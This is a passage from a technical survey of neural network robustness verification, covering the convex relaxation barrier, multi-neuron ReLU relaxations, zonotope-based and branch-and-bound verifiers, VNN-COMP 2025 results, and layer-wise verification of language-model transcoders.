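### Certified accuracy since PRIMA

The best results that Balauca and colleagues list are all for CNN7, trained with boxes and adversarial examples together. (TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so its accuracies are lower throughout.)

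| Benchmark | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 99.2% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 78.8% | 63.2% | 64.4% |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 36.0% | 27.7% | 28.5% |

On CIFAR-10 at the same radius, kPoly certified 45.9% in 2019 and PRIMA certified 48.3% in 2022, on a network with 63.1% ordinary accuracy. Most of the progress since then has come from training better networks, and the earlier figures no longer show what certification can achieve on these benchmarks. On the newer networks, certified accuracy is at most 1.2 points below accuracy under attack, so no certifier could add more than that.

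In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trains a network on adversarial examples, then trains a second one to imitate its internal features, while box bounds keep the second one certifiable. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) have the second network imitate the first one's outputs instead. They report up to 5.4 points more certified accuracy than imitating features gives, and the best certified accuracy so far on several benchmarks, so today's best figures are probably somewhat higher than those in the table. Differences in certified accuracy can come from the code as well as the training method. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) retrained the published best configurations of four methods in one codebase to rule this out for its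 own results.

Tight relaxations are still useful, but now after training. According to De Palma, networks trained only on box bounds can be certified with boxes but lose a lot of standard accuracy. Networks trained with the mixed losses lose less, but need branch and bound for certification. MN-BAB, the verifier that Balauca and colleagues used, guides its branch and bound with multi-neuron relaxations.

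## How precise can grouping become in principle?

kPoly and PRIMA use small groups because larger ones take too much computing time. With unlimited time, a certifier could put all the ReLUs of a layer into one group and compute their exact joint hull. Mao and colleagues proved that even this certifier can't return exact bounds for every network. They count an affine map and the ReLUs after it as two layers, and write P1 for the relaxation that takes the convex hull of each layer's input-output graph. No convex relaxation that handles one layer at a time can be tighter than P1, so the limits of P1 also apply to kPoly and PRIMA.

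### A point the network never reaches

Their example has two inputs, x1 and x2, each in [−1, 1], and computes

z1 = −x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5, z2 = −x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5,
u1 = ReLU(z1), u2 = ReLU(z2),
y = |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|.

Each absolute value needs two more ReLUs, because |v| = ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v).

If z1 and z2 are both positive, then u1 + u2 = −2·x1 − 1, which is at most 1. If only one is positive, its output can reach 2 and the other output is 0. The reachable points (u1, u2) therefore form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two line segments extending from it along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). On the triangle, y = 2 − u1 − u2, which is at least 1. On the segments, one of the two absolute values is always 1. The true minimum of y is therefore 1.

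The convex hull of these points is the larger triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). It contains (1, 1), halfway between the last two corners, and y = 0 at that point. P1 therefore returns a lower bound of 0 and can't prove y ≥ 1. The later layers can't correct this, because P1's constraints for them must be valid for every point in this triangle, including (1, 1).

The larger triangle is also the set of values that (x5, x6) can take in the small network from the earlier sections, so P1 loses no precision there. In general, P1 is exact whenever the set of reachable values is convex after every layer. In the new example, this set stops being convex at the first ReLU layer, and the rest of the network attains its minimum over the convex hull at a point outside the set.

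### Larger errors and more layers at once

If we multiply the output weights by 1,000, the true minimum becomes 1,000 while P1's lower bound stays at 0, so the error can be as large as we like. Choosing a smaller ε doesn't remove the problem, because Mao and colleagues construct such a network for any input region with more than one point.

Scaling the weights also scales the true range, so it doesn't change the relative error. Here the true range is [1, 2] and P1 gives [0, 2], which is twice as wide whatever the factor. Mao and colleagues use another construction to show that this ratio can also grow without limit. An extreme case needs only one input x in [−1, 1]:

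y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)).

This network outputs 0 for every x in the interval. But the pair (ReLU(x), ReLU(1 − x)) is (1, 0) at x = 1 and (0, 2) at x = −1, so the hull contains their midpoint (0.5, 1), where y would be 0.5.

A certifier could also take the hull of several consecutive layers together. Taking all L layers together gives exact bounds, but computing that hull is no easier than the original problem. Mao and colleagues show that grouping a fixed fraction of the layers is not enough, however close that fraction is to 1. Their proof inserts extra ReLU layers between the two halves of the example. These layers leave u1 and u2 unchanged because neither is ever negative.

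For instance, suppose the certifier can join 90% of the layers. The example has five layers by their count, and adding 55 idle layers makes 60. The certifier then joins 54 layers at a time, so no group contains layers from both halves, and (1, 1) stays possible.

Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier. The padded network is artificial, and a certifier could delete the idle layers first, but the theorem only concerns relaxations that take the network as it is.

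The barrier also holds for sigmoid and tanh networks. These functions can't pass values on unchanged, so the proof uses their symmetry instead. For example, tanh(0) is the average of tanh(−c) and tanh(c), so a false point at 0 stays halfway between real points at −c and c after tanh is applied. An affine map then moves the three points back to where they were, and the proof can repeat this for as many layers as needed.

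### The maximum of two numbers

k-ReLU can fall short of P1 even when only one ReLU is unstable. The maximum of two numbers in [0, 1] can be written as

max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2).

The pre-activation x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 1], so the triangle relaxation gives

max(x1, x2) ≤ x2 + 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.5 = 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.5 ≤ 1.5,

although the true maximum is 1. k-ReLU groups only unstable ReLUs, and there is only one here, so it gives 1.5 for every k.

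The network also has to carry x2 past the ReLU layer. A second ReLU does this, and it is stable because x2 is never negative. If the constraints may also involve this stable neuron's input, they include

ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2.

The inequality ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2 holds because x1 is at most 1 and 1 − x2 is never negative. Adding x2 to both sides gives max(x1, x2) ≤ 1, which is exact. Mao and colleagues write M1 for the relaxation that takes the joint hull of all of a layer's pre-activations and one ReLU output. They extend the example to d numbers by taking the maximum of the first two, then of that result and the third, and so on, and M1 is exact at every stage.

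*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* bounds each ReLU in terms of the affine layer's inputs and reaches the same inequality without the second neuron. If those inputs range over a box, the paper's main theorem lists every inequality needed for the exact convex hull. In this example, the upper bounds are ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ x1 and ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. With more inputs, there can be far more upper bounds, as many as 1,260 for ten inputs and about 10^237 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

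Fortunately, the solver doesn't need the whole list. Given a point, it can find the tightest upper bound there as follows:

1. Set every input to the end of its interval that makes the pre-activation largest.
2. Sort the inputs by how close the given point is to the other end, relative to the length of each interval.
3. Move the inputs to that other end one at a time, closest first, and stop before the pre-activation becomes negative.

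The inputs that have moved and the one that would move next determine the inequality. For x1 = x2 = 1, the procedure starts with a pre-activation of 1. Moving x2 lowers it to 0. Moving x1 as well would lower it to −1, so only x2 moves, and the inequality is ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. The search takes time linear in the number of inputs if it uses a faster method than sorting.

At some points, the improvement over the triangle relaxation grows in proportion to the number of inputs. But this theorem assumes that the inputs vary independently, which they usually don't in later layers.

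### Can a different network for the same function help?

Many networks compute the same function, and a relaxation can be exact on one of them and loose on another. Mao and colleagues prove that for any network and any input region, there is a second network that gives the same outputs on that region and on which P1 is exact. They simply clip the output. If its true range is [m, n], they append

c(y) = m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n),

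which leaves every real output unchanged. The difference between the two ReLUs always lies between 0 and n − m, and their joint hull preserves this. In the example with the point (1, 1), clipping to [1, 2] raises P1's lower bound from 0 to 1. But this isn't an algorithm, since we need to know m and n to build the second network, and these are the numbers we wanted the certifier to find.

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, asked the same question about relaxations that treat each ReLU separately. They looked for a single network on which the relaxation is exact for every input box. The table shows whether such a network always exists for piecewise linear functions of one input.

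| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| boxes | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly, with a fixed lower line | yes | yes | left open |
| triangles | yes | yes | left open |
| joint hulls, any group size | yes | yes | yes |

Boxes, triangles and DeepPoly can give different bounds for |x| on [−1, 1]. If the function is written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), boxes give the range [0, 2] and triangles give the exact range [0, 1]. DeepPoly is also exact here if it uses y ≥ 0 as the lower bound for both ReLUs. If the function is written as −x + 2·ReLU(x), triangles are still exact, but DeepPoly's lower bound drops to −1. More generally, Baader and colleagues show that, among networks that encode convex functions, triangles are exact on exponentially more than DeepPoly is.

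With two or more inputs, triangle bounds can't always be exact, even for functions that are both monotone and convex. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for max(x1, x2) has exact triangle bounds on every box. This is surprising because we can find the exact range of a monotone function on a box just by evaluating it at the lowest and highest corners.

Mao and colleagues present their rewriting theorem as something that single-neuron relaxations can't match. However, the two results set different standards. Baader and colleagues want one network that works for every box, while the rewriting theorem fixes the input region first. For a fixed region with known m and n, even box analysis can be exact, if we write the clipping as

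c(y) = n − ReLU((n − m) − ReLU(y − m)).

The inner ReLU is never negative, so the outer one lies between 0 and n − m, and c(y) lies between m and n. Box analysis finds these bounds however loose its range for y was. (Baader and colleagues use the same nesting to show that boxes can be exact for monotone functions.)

The rewriting theorem alone therefore doesn't show that joint hulls are better, but the maximum example does, because M1 gives exact bounds for the network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) on every box inside [0, 1] × [0, 1].

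### Splitting the input region

Both kinds of relaxation become exact if the certifier splits the problem into enough parts. Mao and colleagues compare how many parts each needs when every split fixes the sign of one unstable pre-activation. In their comparison, a single-neuron method stops splitting a part only when all its ReLUs are stable. P1 can stop earlier, as soon as the reachable values form a convex set after every layer. In the small network, the single-neuron method needs four parts and P1 needs one.

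They prove that P1 never needs more parts than a single-neuron method. Their discussion calls this "strictly lower", but the two numbers are equal when no ReLU is unstable. In other cases, the difference can be exponential. For the maximum of d numbers, P1 needs one part and the single-neuron method needs 2^(d−1), which is 524,288 when d = 20.

This comparison assumes the worst order of splits and requires every ReLU to become stable. A verifier that only has to prove that the maximum is at most 1 can manage with far fewer parts. If it splits the last ReLU first, the output in one part is x_d, which is at most 1, so that part is finished. The other part is the same problem with d − 1 numbers. For d = 20, this takes 20 parts, even with the triangle relaxation.

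Splitting also works on the example where P1 fails. Triangles alone are enough to prove y ≥ 1 after a split into three parts: z1 ≤ 0; z1 ≥ 0 with z2 ≤ 0; and z1 ≥ 0 with z2 ≥ 0. Mao and colleagues note in their conference poster that using fewer parts doesn't necessarily reduce computing time, because joint hulls can make each part take longer.

### Hardness with few inputs

The universal convex barrier applies to convex relaxations regardless of how long they run. Hardness results cover all algorithms, but they depend on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP. Verification is hard in general, and Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) address whether it is easier for networks with few inputs in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. They show that the time needed grows steeply with the number of inputs, even with one hidden layer.

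With one hidden layer and no biases, verification is closely related to zonotopes. Consider the zonotope of all points t1·a1 + … + tn·an, where each t lies between 0 and 1. The largest value of x·v over its points v is

ReLU(a1·x) + … + ReLU(an·x),

because the best choice is t = 1 where a·x is positive and t = 0 elsewhere. A network that subtracts a second sum of this kind, with vectors b1, …, bm, therefore never gives a positive output exactly when the first zonotope lies inside the second. For example, ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2) compares the unit square with its diagonal. The square isn't contained in the diagonal, and the output is indeed positive at (1, −1).

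Checking a zonotope against a list of linear inequalities is easy with the range formula. Checking whether it lies inside another zonotope is much harder. To prove this, Froese and colleagues encode the problem of finding k nodes in a graph, one of each of k colours, that are all connected to one another. Their network has k inputs:

- Each node has a number, and each input chooses a node of its colour. The output gains up to 1 for each input, but only if the input is close to the number of such a node.
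- The output also gains up to 1 for each pair of inputs, if their sum is close to the sum for two connected nodes. The numbers are chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum.

For k = 3, the output reaches 6 if three suitable nodes exist and never exceeds 5 otherwise. A fast verifier for networks with few inputs could therefore find such groups of nodes quickly, which most researchers consider impossible. Removing the biases turns this into a question about zonotopes.

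For a network with d inputs and at most n ReLUs in each of h hidden layers, we can list all the regions on which the network is linear and check each one. This takes time n^(h·d), up to a polynomial factor. Froese and colleagues show that this running time is essentially the best possible under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption stronger than P ≠ NP. For the aircraft collision avoidance networks, which have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, n^(h·d) is 50^30, or about 10^51.

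The method can still be practical in simple cases. A brightness change without clipping, applied to a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs, produces at most 1,001 pieces to check. If the number of layers is unlimited, however, verification is NP-hard even for a single input.

Froese and colleagues also prove that approximating a network's maximum within any constant factor is NP-hard. So if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time certifier, convex or not, can guarantee bounds within a constant factor of the true maximum on every network.

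### What this means for trained networks

The barrier is proved by fixing a relaxation and then constructing a network on which it fails. Ordinary training doesn't select for such networks, and certified training adapts the network to suit the relaxation. The theorems therefore don't establish how large the error is on a typical trained network, or how often it prevents certification.

This can't yet be answered from the experiments either. On the MNIST ConvSmall network, for example, PRIMA left 148 images undecided. It could have failed to certify any that are robust because of its small groups, its approximate hulls, its solver time limits or the universal barrier. Telling these causes apart would require running P1 on the same network, which can take exponential time.

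A robustness proof also needs only a positive lower bound on each margin, not exact bounds. Baader and colleagues recall an earlier theorem that any continuous function on a bounded region can be approximated by a network whose box bounds are as close to exact as we like. Boxes are therefore precise enough in principle if we are free to choose the network. The theorem doesn't establish whether training can find such a network, or whether it would be small enough to use.

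On their poster, Mao and colleagues argue that the barrier is a reason not to give up more speed for precision than current methods do. I don't think this follows from the theorem, because a large worst-case error on constructed networks doesn't show how many more images a tighter relaxation would certify on trained ones. In their paper, they suggest using joint hulls when splitting into cases and during training, but leave the algorithms to future work.

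*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes a compromise between precision and speed. The method starts from a single-neuron relaxation, uses a heuristic to select a small subset of neurons, and computes joint bounds only for those.

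## What else could the same computing time buy?

Instead of computing joint hulls, a certifier with a few minutes for each image can use a solver to narrow the neurons' intervals, replace the zonotope with a more flexible shape, or split the problem into cases and bound each case quickly. Some verifiers combine these methods with joint hulls.

### Narrower intervals from a solver

DeepZ encloses an unstable ReLU in a parallelogram of area −l·u, where [l, u] is its estimate of the pre-activation's range. In deep layers this estimate can be much too wide, which makes the parallelogram too large. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced RefineZono, which runs DeepZ but uses a solver to narrow the intervals after affine layers.

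The solver can find the exact intervals. For each unstable ReLU, it introduces a number a that must be 0 or 1 and requires

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a).

If a = 1, these inequalities force y = x, and if a = 0, they force y = 0. Finding the smallest and largest values of a pre-activation under such constraints is an MILP. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the same inequalities describe the triangle relaxation, and the problem becomes a linear program (LP), which is faster to solve but gives looser intervals. RefineZono uses MILP in the early layers, LP in the next ones and plain DeepZ in the rest. It skips the first layer because the intervals there are already exact.

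In an example from Singh and colleagues, DeepZ gives one pre-activation the interval [−1.5, 1]. MILP narrows this to [−1, 1], which cuts the parallelogram's area from 1.5 to 1. After an LP step at the output, the correct label's score is at least 3.25 and the other label's is at most 3, which proves robustness. With DeepZ alone, these bounds are 1.65 and 3.6. The affine form still allows values down to −1.5 after the refinement, so RefineZono must store the narrower interval separately.

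Both ReLUs in the small network are in the first layer, so their intervals can't be narrowed. The LP for the output gives x7 ≤ 5, and only an MILP for the whole network gives x7 ≤ 4. A narrower interval shrinks the shape around one ReLU, but it doesn't constrain x5 and x6 together as a joint hull does.

Each neuron needs two solver calls, so RefineZono must ration them. It ranks the neurons in a layer by the width of their intervals and the size of their outgoing weights, and gives the top ones the most time. For fully connected MNIST networks, the limit was one second per problem. A solver that runs out of time still returns a valid but looser bound. The order of the neurons matters a little, since reversing it on one network left two fewer images certified.

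The table shows the percentage of images certified, with the average time per image, for the first 100 test images without the misclassified ones.

| Network | Training | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | ordinary | 0.02 | 31% (0.6 s) | 47% (0.2 s) | 67% (194 s) |
| MNIST 9×200 | ordinary | 0.015 | 12% (3.7 s) | 30% (0.9 s) | 38% (826 s) |
| MNIST ConvSmall | ordinary | 0.12 | 7% (1.4 s) | 13% (6 s) | 21% (748 s) |
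| CIFAR-10 6×100 | ordinary | 0.0012 | 31% (4 s) | 46% (0.6 s) | 46% (765 s) |
| MNIST 5×100 | DiffAI | 0.07 | 38% (0.6 s) | 53% (0.3 s) | 53% (381 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.2 | 79% (7 s) | 78% (61 s) | 80% (193 s) |

Refinement more than doubled DeepZ's result on the first three networks. But DeepPoly achieved part of this gain in seconds, and all of it on two of the networks. Singh and colleagues expected refinement to work better on top of DeepPoly, which is how kPoly and PRIMA later used it.

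Running time depends more on how many neurons need refining than on how many the network has. ConvBig has almost ten times as many neurons as ConvSmall, but RefineZono took about a quarter of the time on it because robust training left few neurons to refine.

RefineZono works best on networks small enough to solve exactly. At ε = 0.03 on an MNIST network with 160 neurons, DeepZ certified fewer than 40% of the images, while an MILP for the whole network certified 85%. The zonotope's main contribution here is to speed up the exact solver, which took 28 seconds per image with DeepZ's intervals in the encoding, compared with 35 with LP intervals and 123 with box intervals.

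### Zonotopes with constraints

Zonotopes are symmetric, so no zonotope can equal the triangle of values that (x5, x6) takes in the small network. A constrained zonotope can. With two fresh noise symbols f1 and f2,

x5 = 1 + f1, x6 = 1 + f2, f1 + f2 ≤ 0

describes exactly this triangle, and the largest value of x5 + 2·x6 on it is 4. The same construction works for any bounded polytope: put a box around it, with one symbol per coordinate, and add the polytope's inequalities. Constrained zonotopes can therefore describe every convex shape with flat faces, including joint hulls.

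The certifier still has to find useful constraints and compute bounds under them. Lemesle and colleagues compute the bounds with PyRAT's multiplier search, described earlier. The verifiers nnenum and NNV use star sets, which also combine generators with linear constraints, and they tighten the bounds by linear programming. In the tests on quantised aircraft networks, constraints tightened the bounds, but solving the linear programs made the analysis far slower.

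### Polynomial zonotopes

A polynomial zonotope may multiply noise symbols together. Each variable has the form

x = c + g1·(a product of powers of e1, …, ep) + g2·(another such product) + …,

and it can have ordinary noise terms as well. The pair x = e1, y = e1² traces a parabola, for example. A plain zonotope would have to replace the square with 0.5 + 0.5·e2, which fills the whole rectangle [−1, 1] × [0, 1]. Polynomial zonotopes can therefore be curved and need not be convex, whereas zonotopes, constrained zonotopes and joint hulls all contain the average of any two of their points.

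Such products arise when the weights are uncertain as well as the inputs. Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) study analog neural networks, in which physical circuits do the arithmetic and small manufacturing differences change the weights. They model each weight as a degree-3 polynomial in two transistor properties, plus a small error. The same two properties affect all the weights, so their effects are correlated throughout the network. At each layer, the CORA toolbox multiplies a set of weight matrices by a set of neuron values, and polynomial zonotopes can represent that product.

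For one MNIST image, simulating 1,000 circuits took 8.2 hours on a fully connected network and 23.4 hours on a convolutional one. The set-based analysis took 1.8 and 3.4 seconds, after a one-time set-up of 12 minutes. The comparison is only with simulation, so it doesn't show how much the polynomial terms improve on a plain zonotope. The sets contained only about 98% to 99.5% of the simulated outputs, because the model covers a chosen range of manufacturing differences. On the convolutional network, ordinary accuracy was 93%, and verified accuracy fell from 81% to 28% as the range widened from one standard deviation to three.

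Smooth functions such as the sigmoid need a polynomial approximation with a proved error bound. Most tools use a Taylor expansion, which is accurate near one point but can fail on a wide interval. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) instead uses Chebyshev polynomials fitted to the whole interval. For 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1] with polynomials of degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide. The paper also reports certifying an MNIST classifier against brightness and contrast changes where interval arithmetic certifies nothing, though interval arithmetic is a weak baseline for such changes.

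A ReLU is not a polynomial, and Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues enclose it by standard methods. For an ordinary ReLU classifier with fixed weights, there is less reason to expect a large gain from polynomial terms.

### A zonotope inside a dual bound

Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification*, keep the plain zonotope but use it differently. Their starting point is a dual method, which separates a network into parts and penalises disagreement between them. On the small network, for any numbers r3 and r4, x7 is at most the sum of two maxima:

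- the maximum of r3·(x1 + x2) + r4·(x1 − x2) over the inputs,
- the maximum of ReLU(x3) + 2·ReLU(x4) − r3·x3 − r4·x4 over some set P that contains all reachable pairs (x3, x4).

In the real network x3 = x1 + x2 and x4 = x1 − x2, so the terms with r3 and r4 cancel. With r3 = 0.5 and r4 = 1, the first maximum is 2. If P is the square, the second maximum is 3 and the bound is 5. No other choice of r3 and r4 does better, as we would expect from the convex relaxation barrier. If P is the diamond, the second maximum is 2 and the bound is 4, which proves the property.

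The second maximum is easy to find here because the function is convex and the diamond has only four corners, but a zonotope for a real layer has far too many corners to check. Maximising a weighted sum of ReLUs over it is a verification problem for a network with one hidden layer, so in practice the certifier has to relax this step too.

### Splitting with cheap bounds

Branch and bound splits the problem at one unstable ReLU, usually into a case where its pre-activation is positive and a case where it is negative. It bounds each case with a fast relaxation and splits a case again only if its bound is still too loose.

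In the small network, one split is enough, even with the single-neuron upper line x6 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 1:

- if x3 ≤ 0, then x5 = 0 and x7 ≤ x4 + 2 ≤ 4,
- if x3 ≥ 0, then x5 = x3 and x7 ≤ x3 + x4 + 2 = 2·x1 + 2 ≤ 4.

Splitting at x4 instead leaves the bound at 5, because in the case x4 ≥ 0 the triangle relaxation still allows x5 = 1 at x3 = 0. Every branch-and-bound verifier therefore needs a good rule for choosing where to split.

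The best-known verifier of this kind is α,β-CROWN. Its developers describe it in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, a report by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) on an annual verifier competition. The verifier computes linear bounds by back-substitution, much as DeepPoly does, but on a graphics processor. α and β stand for two sets of numbers that it tunes to tighten these bounds.

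Each α is the slope of a lower line. DeepPoly uses either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x, but y ≥ α·x is valid for every α from 0 to 1, and gradient ascent can search for the slopes that give the best final bound. Changing the slopes can't improve the small network's upper bound of 5, because that bound depends only on the upper lines.

The β multipliers enforce the splits. In the case x3 ≥ 0 above, x7 is at least x3 because x6 is never negative. Back-substitution then gives a lower bound of −2, because it minimizes x3 = x1 + x2 over the whole input box, including points where x3 is negative, which belong to the other case. Subtracting β·x3 with β ≥ 0 can't raise the expression when x3 ≥ 0, so the bound remains valid, and β = 1 raises it to 0.

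α,β-CROWN also includes GCP-CROWN, which adds cutting planes. A cutting plane is a linear inequality that all real network values satisfy but that removes part of the relaxation. The inequality 2·x5 + 2·x6 − x3 − x4 ≤ 2 from the joint hull is one example. For small networks, α,β-CROWN can also hand the problem to an MILP solver, together with its own tight intervals, much as RefineZono does. Kaulen and colleagues don't give results with and without the cutting planes, so the competition scores can't tell us how much these contribute.

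### Joint hulls inside branch and bound

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) adds PRIMA's constraints on grouped ReLUs to branch and bound. Its verifier, MN-BaB, gives each joint constraint a multiplier γ ≥ 0 and tunes it by gradient ascent along with the α and β, instead of solving a linear program for each case.

We can follow this on the small network without any splitting. The joint inequality says that 2 + x3 + x4 − 2·x5 − 2·x6 is never negative, so adding γ times this expression to x7 gives a valid upper bound:

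x7 ≤ (1 − 2γ)·x5 + (2 − 2γ)·x6 + γ·(x3 + x4) + 2γ.

For γ between 0 and 0.5, replacing x5 and x6 by their upper lines gives

x7 ≤ 0.5·x3 + x4 + 3 − 2γ ≤ 5 − 2γ.

At γ = 0 this is the single-neuron bound of 5, and at γ = 0.5 it is the exact value, 4.

The multipliers also help choose splits. If a constraint has a large γ, the bound depends heavily on it, and MN-BaB's own rule, ACS, splits at the neuron with the largest total influence through such constraints. An adjustment called CAB also accounts for how much computation each split would need.

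Ferrari and colleagues measured each component on two residual networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255, using 100 images. ResNet6-A is less regularised than ResNet6-B and harder to verify. At most 75 images can be robust for ResNet6-A and at most 71 for ResNet6-B. BaBSR is an older splitting rule that ignores the joint constraints.

| Splitting rule | Joint constraints | ResNet6-A | ResNet6-B |
|---|---|---|---|
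| no splitting | no | 30 (0.4 s) | 58 (0.7 s) |
| no splitting | yes | 39 (13 s) | 61 (4 s) |
| BaBSR | no | 42 (247 s) | 61 (78 s) |
| BaBSR | yes | 47 (213 s) | 63 (66 s) |
| BaBSR with CAB | no | 46 (219 s) | 63 (65 s) |
| BaBSR with CAB | yes | 48 (203 s) | 65 (51 s) |
| ACS with CAB | yes | 55 (171 s) | 67 (38 s) |

With the same splitting rule, joint constraints let the verifier certify two to five more images and also save time. Each case takes longer, but the constraints cut the number of cases by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Ferrari and colleagues also state that the constraints increase the number of verified images on ResNet6-A by 20%. This figure fits the increase from 46 to 55 images, which includes the change to the ACS splitting rule. ACS can't run without joint constraints, so the comparison is fair for the two combined, but the constraints alone account for less than half of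 the gain.

The paper also compares MN-BaB with other verifiers, and the table shows their certified accuracy and average time. ERAN here combines PRIMA with partial MILP encodings, β-CROWN is the part of α,β-CROWN without cutting planes, and the MN-BaB column uses ACS with CAB.

| Network | ERAN | β-CROWN | MN-BaB | At most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall | 73.2% (38 s) | 71.6% (46 s) | 70.3% (26 s) | 73.2% |
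| MNIST ConvBig | 78.6% (6 s) | 77.7% (78 s) | 77.2% (46 s) | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 48.2% (128 s) | 50.3% (55 s) | 51.5% (37 s) | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet6-A | 45% (115 s) | 52% (263 s) | 55% (171 s) | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet8-A | 11% (363 s) | 18% (497 s) | 23% (371 s) | 70% |

On the two MNIST networks, ERAN certified every image that could be robust. Most of the images that PRIMA had left undecided on ConvSmall were therefore robust, and MILP was enough to settle them. On the larger and less regularised networks, ERAN fell behind and MN-BaB did best. The abstract's "up to 28%" gain is the increase from 18 to 23 certified images on ResNet8-A, where 47 images remain undecided.

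### Does all branch and bound use single-neuron bounds?

Some branch-and-bound methods already use multi-neuron constraints. MN-BaB does, and so does the earlier framework OVAL, whose constraints come from *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* and are classed as multi-neuron by Ferrari and colleagues. Both are counterexamples to the statement by Mao and colleagues, who proved the universal convex barrier, that all existing branch-and-bound methods use single-neuron relaxations.

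MN-BaB's much smaller number of cases is consistent with Mao and colleagues' theorem, in which P1, the exact hull of a whole layer, can reduce the number of cases exponentially. However, MN-BaB doesn't use P1. It first bounds each case with DeepPoly and then adds approximate hulls of small groups of neurons, so the possible exponential reduction remains untested.

### The 2025 competition

VNN-COMP gives each team a choice of cloud machines of equal cost and sets a time limit for each problem. Proving a property or finding a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Each benchmark then contributes up to 100 points to the final score.

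Seven tools finished in 2025. α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021, with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points. NeuralSAT, which combines bound propagation with techniques from logic solvers, came second with 1,430.2. PyRAT (1,228.4) and CORA (987.2), which both use zonotopes, came third and fourth. NNV and nnenum, which came fifth and sixth, use star sets, along with zonotopes for part of the analysis.

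No team mentions k-ReLU hulls in its description. The closest technique is the cutting planes in α,β-CROWN, which can constrain several neurons jointly. MN-BaB competed in an earlier competition but not in this one.

The table shows how many properties the top four tools proved on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 139 | 139 | 139 | 137 |
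| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 30 | 433 | 425 | 331 | 338 |
| CORA (small image classifiers) | 784 or 3,072 | 22 | 21 | 20 | 19 |
| malware classification | about 4,000 | 131 | 127 | 121 | 88 |
| CIFAR-100 (residual networks) | 3,072 | 100 | 87 | 61 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet (residual networks) | 9,408 | 137 | 116 | 68 | 0 |
| vision transformers | 3,072 | 125 | 67 | 83 | not entered |

Zonotope tools are competitive when the network is small or has few inputs. They do worse on residual networks for colour images, where a zonotope needs thousands of generators from the start. But these results compare whole tools, so they don't isolate the effect of zonotopes. All four tools split problems into cases, and PyRAT ran on a machine without a graphics card while the other three had one. Even so, PyRAT proved more properties than NeuralSAT on the vision transformers.

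The organisers scored the results twice because some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. The second scoring accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 10^−6. Under this rule, α,β-CROWN had the top score on every regular benchmark, and the order of the first four stayed the same. On a benchmark designed to test soundness, however, 12 of NeuralSAT's proofs and 18 of CORA's became wrong answers, so differences this small matter for any certifier that doesn't control rounding.

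The next competition was due in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*), so the ranking may have changed since.

### One layer of a language model at a time

Ladner and Althoff, two members of the CORA team, have applied formal verification to language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines the replacement networks that researchers use to interpret these models. A transcoder, for instance, imitates one layer of the model but has sparse features that people can label. An auditor who relies on these labels needs to know that the transcoder computes nearly the same thing as the layer, even when someone rewords the input.

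To check this, they run the layer and its replacement side by side, subtract the outputs, and use a verifier to prove that every coordinate of the difference stays within [−δ, δ]. They build the input set by replacing words with synonyms. A binary search finds the smallest δ the verifier can prove, and attacks give a lower bound on the true smallest δ.

For GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, they proved a δ below 1 for a sparse autoencoder at layer 1. A sparse autoencoder has similar features but reconstructs the model's internal state. The proved δ was larger at later layers, and the attacks also found larger differences there, so loose bounds aren't the only cause. Fine-tuning the autoencoder at layer 6 with a loss on the whole reachable set reduced the proved δ by about 90%, but even then only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the top 20. CORA's developers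 use batches of zonotopes on a graphics card for this kind of training.

The verifiers don't scale to a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff build a new input set at each layer instead of carrying one set through the model. Each proof covers only one layer and the set constructed for it.

### When does each option pay?

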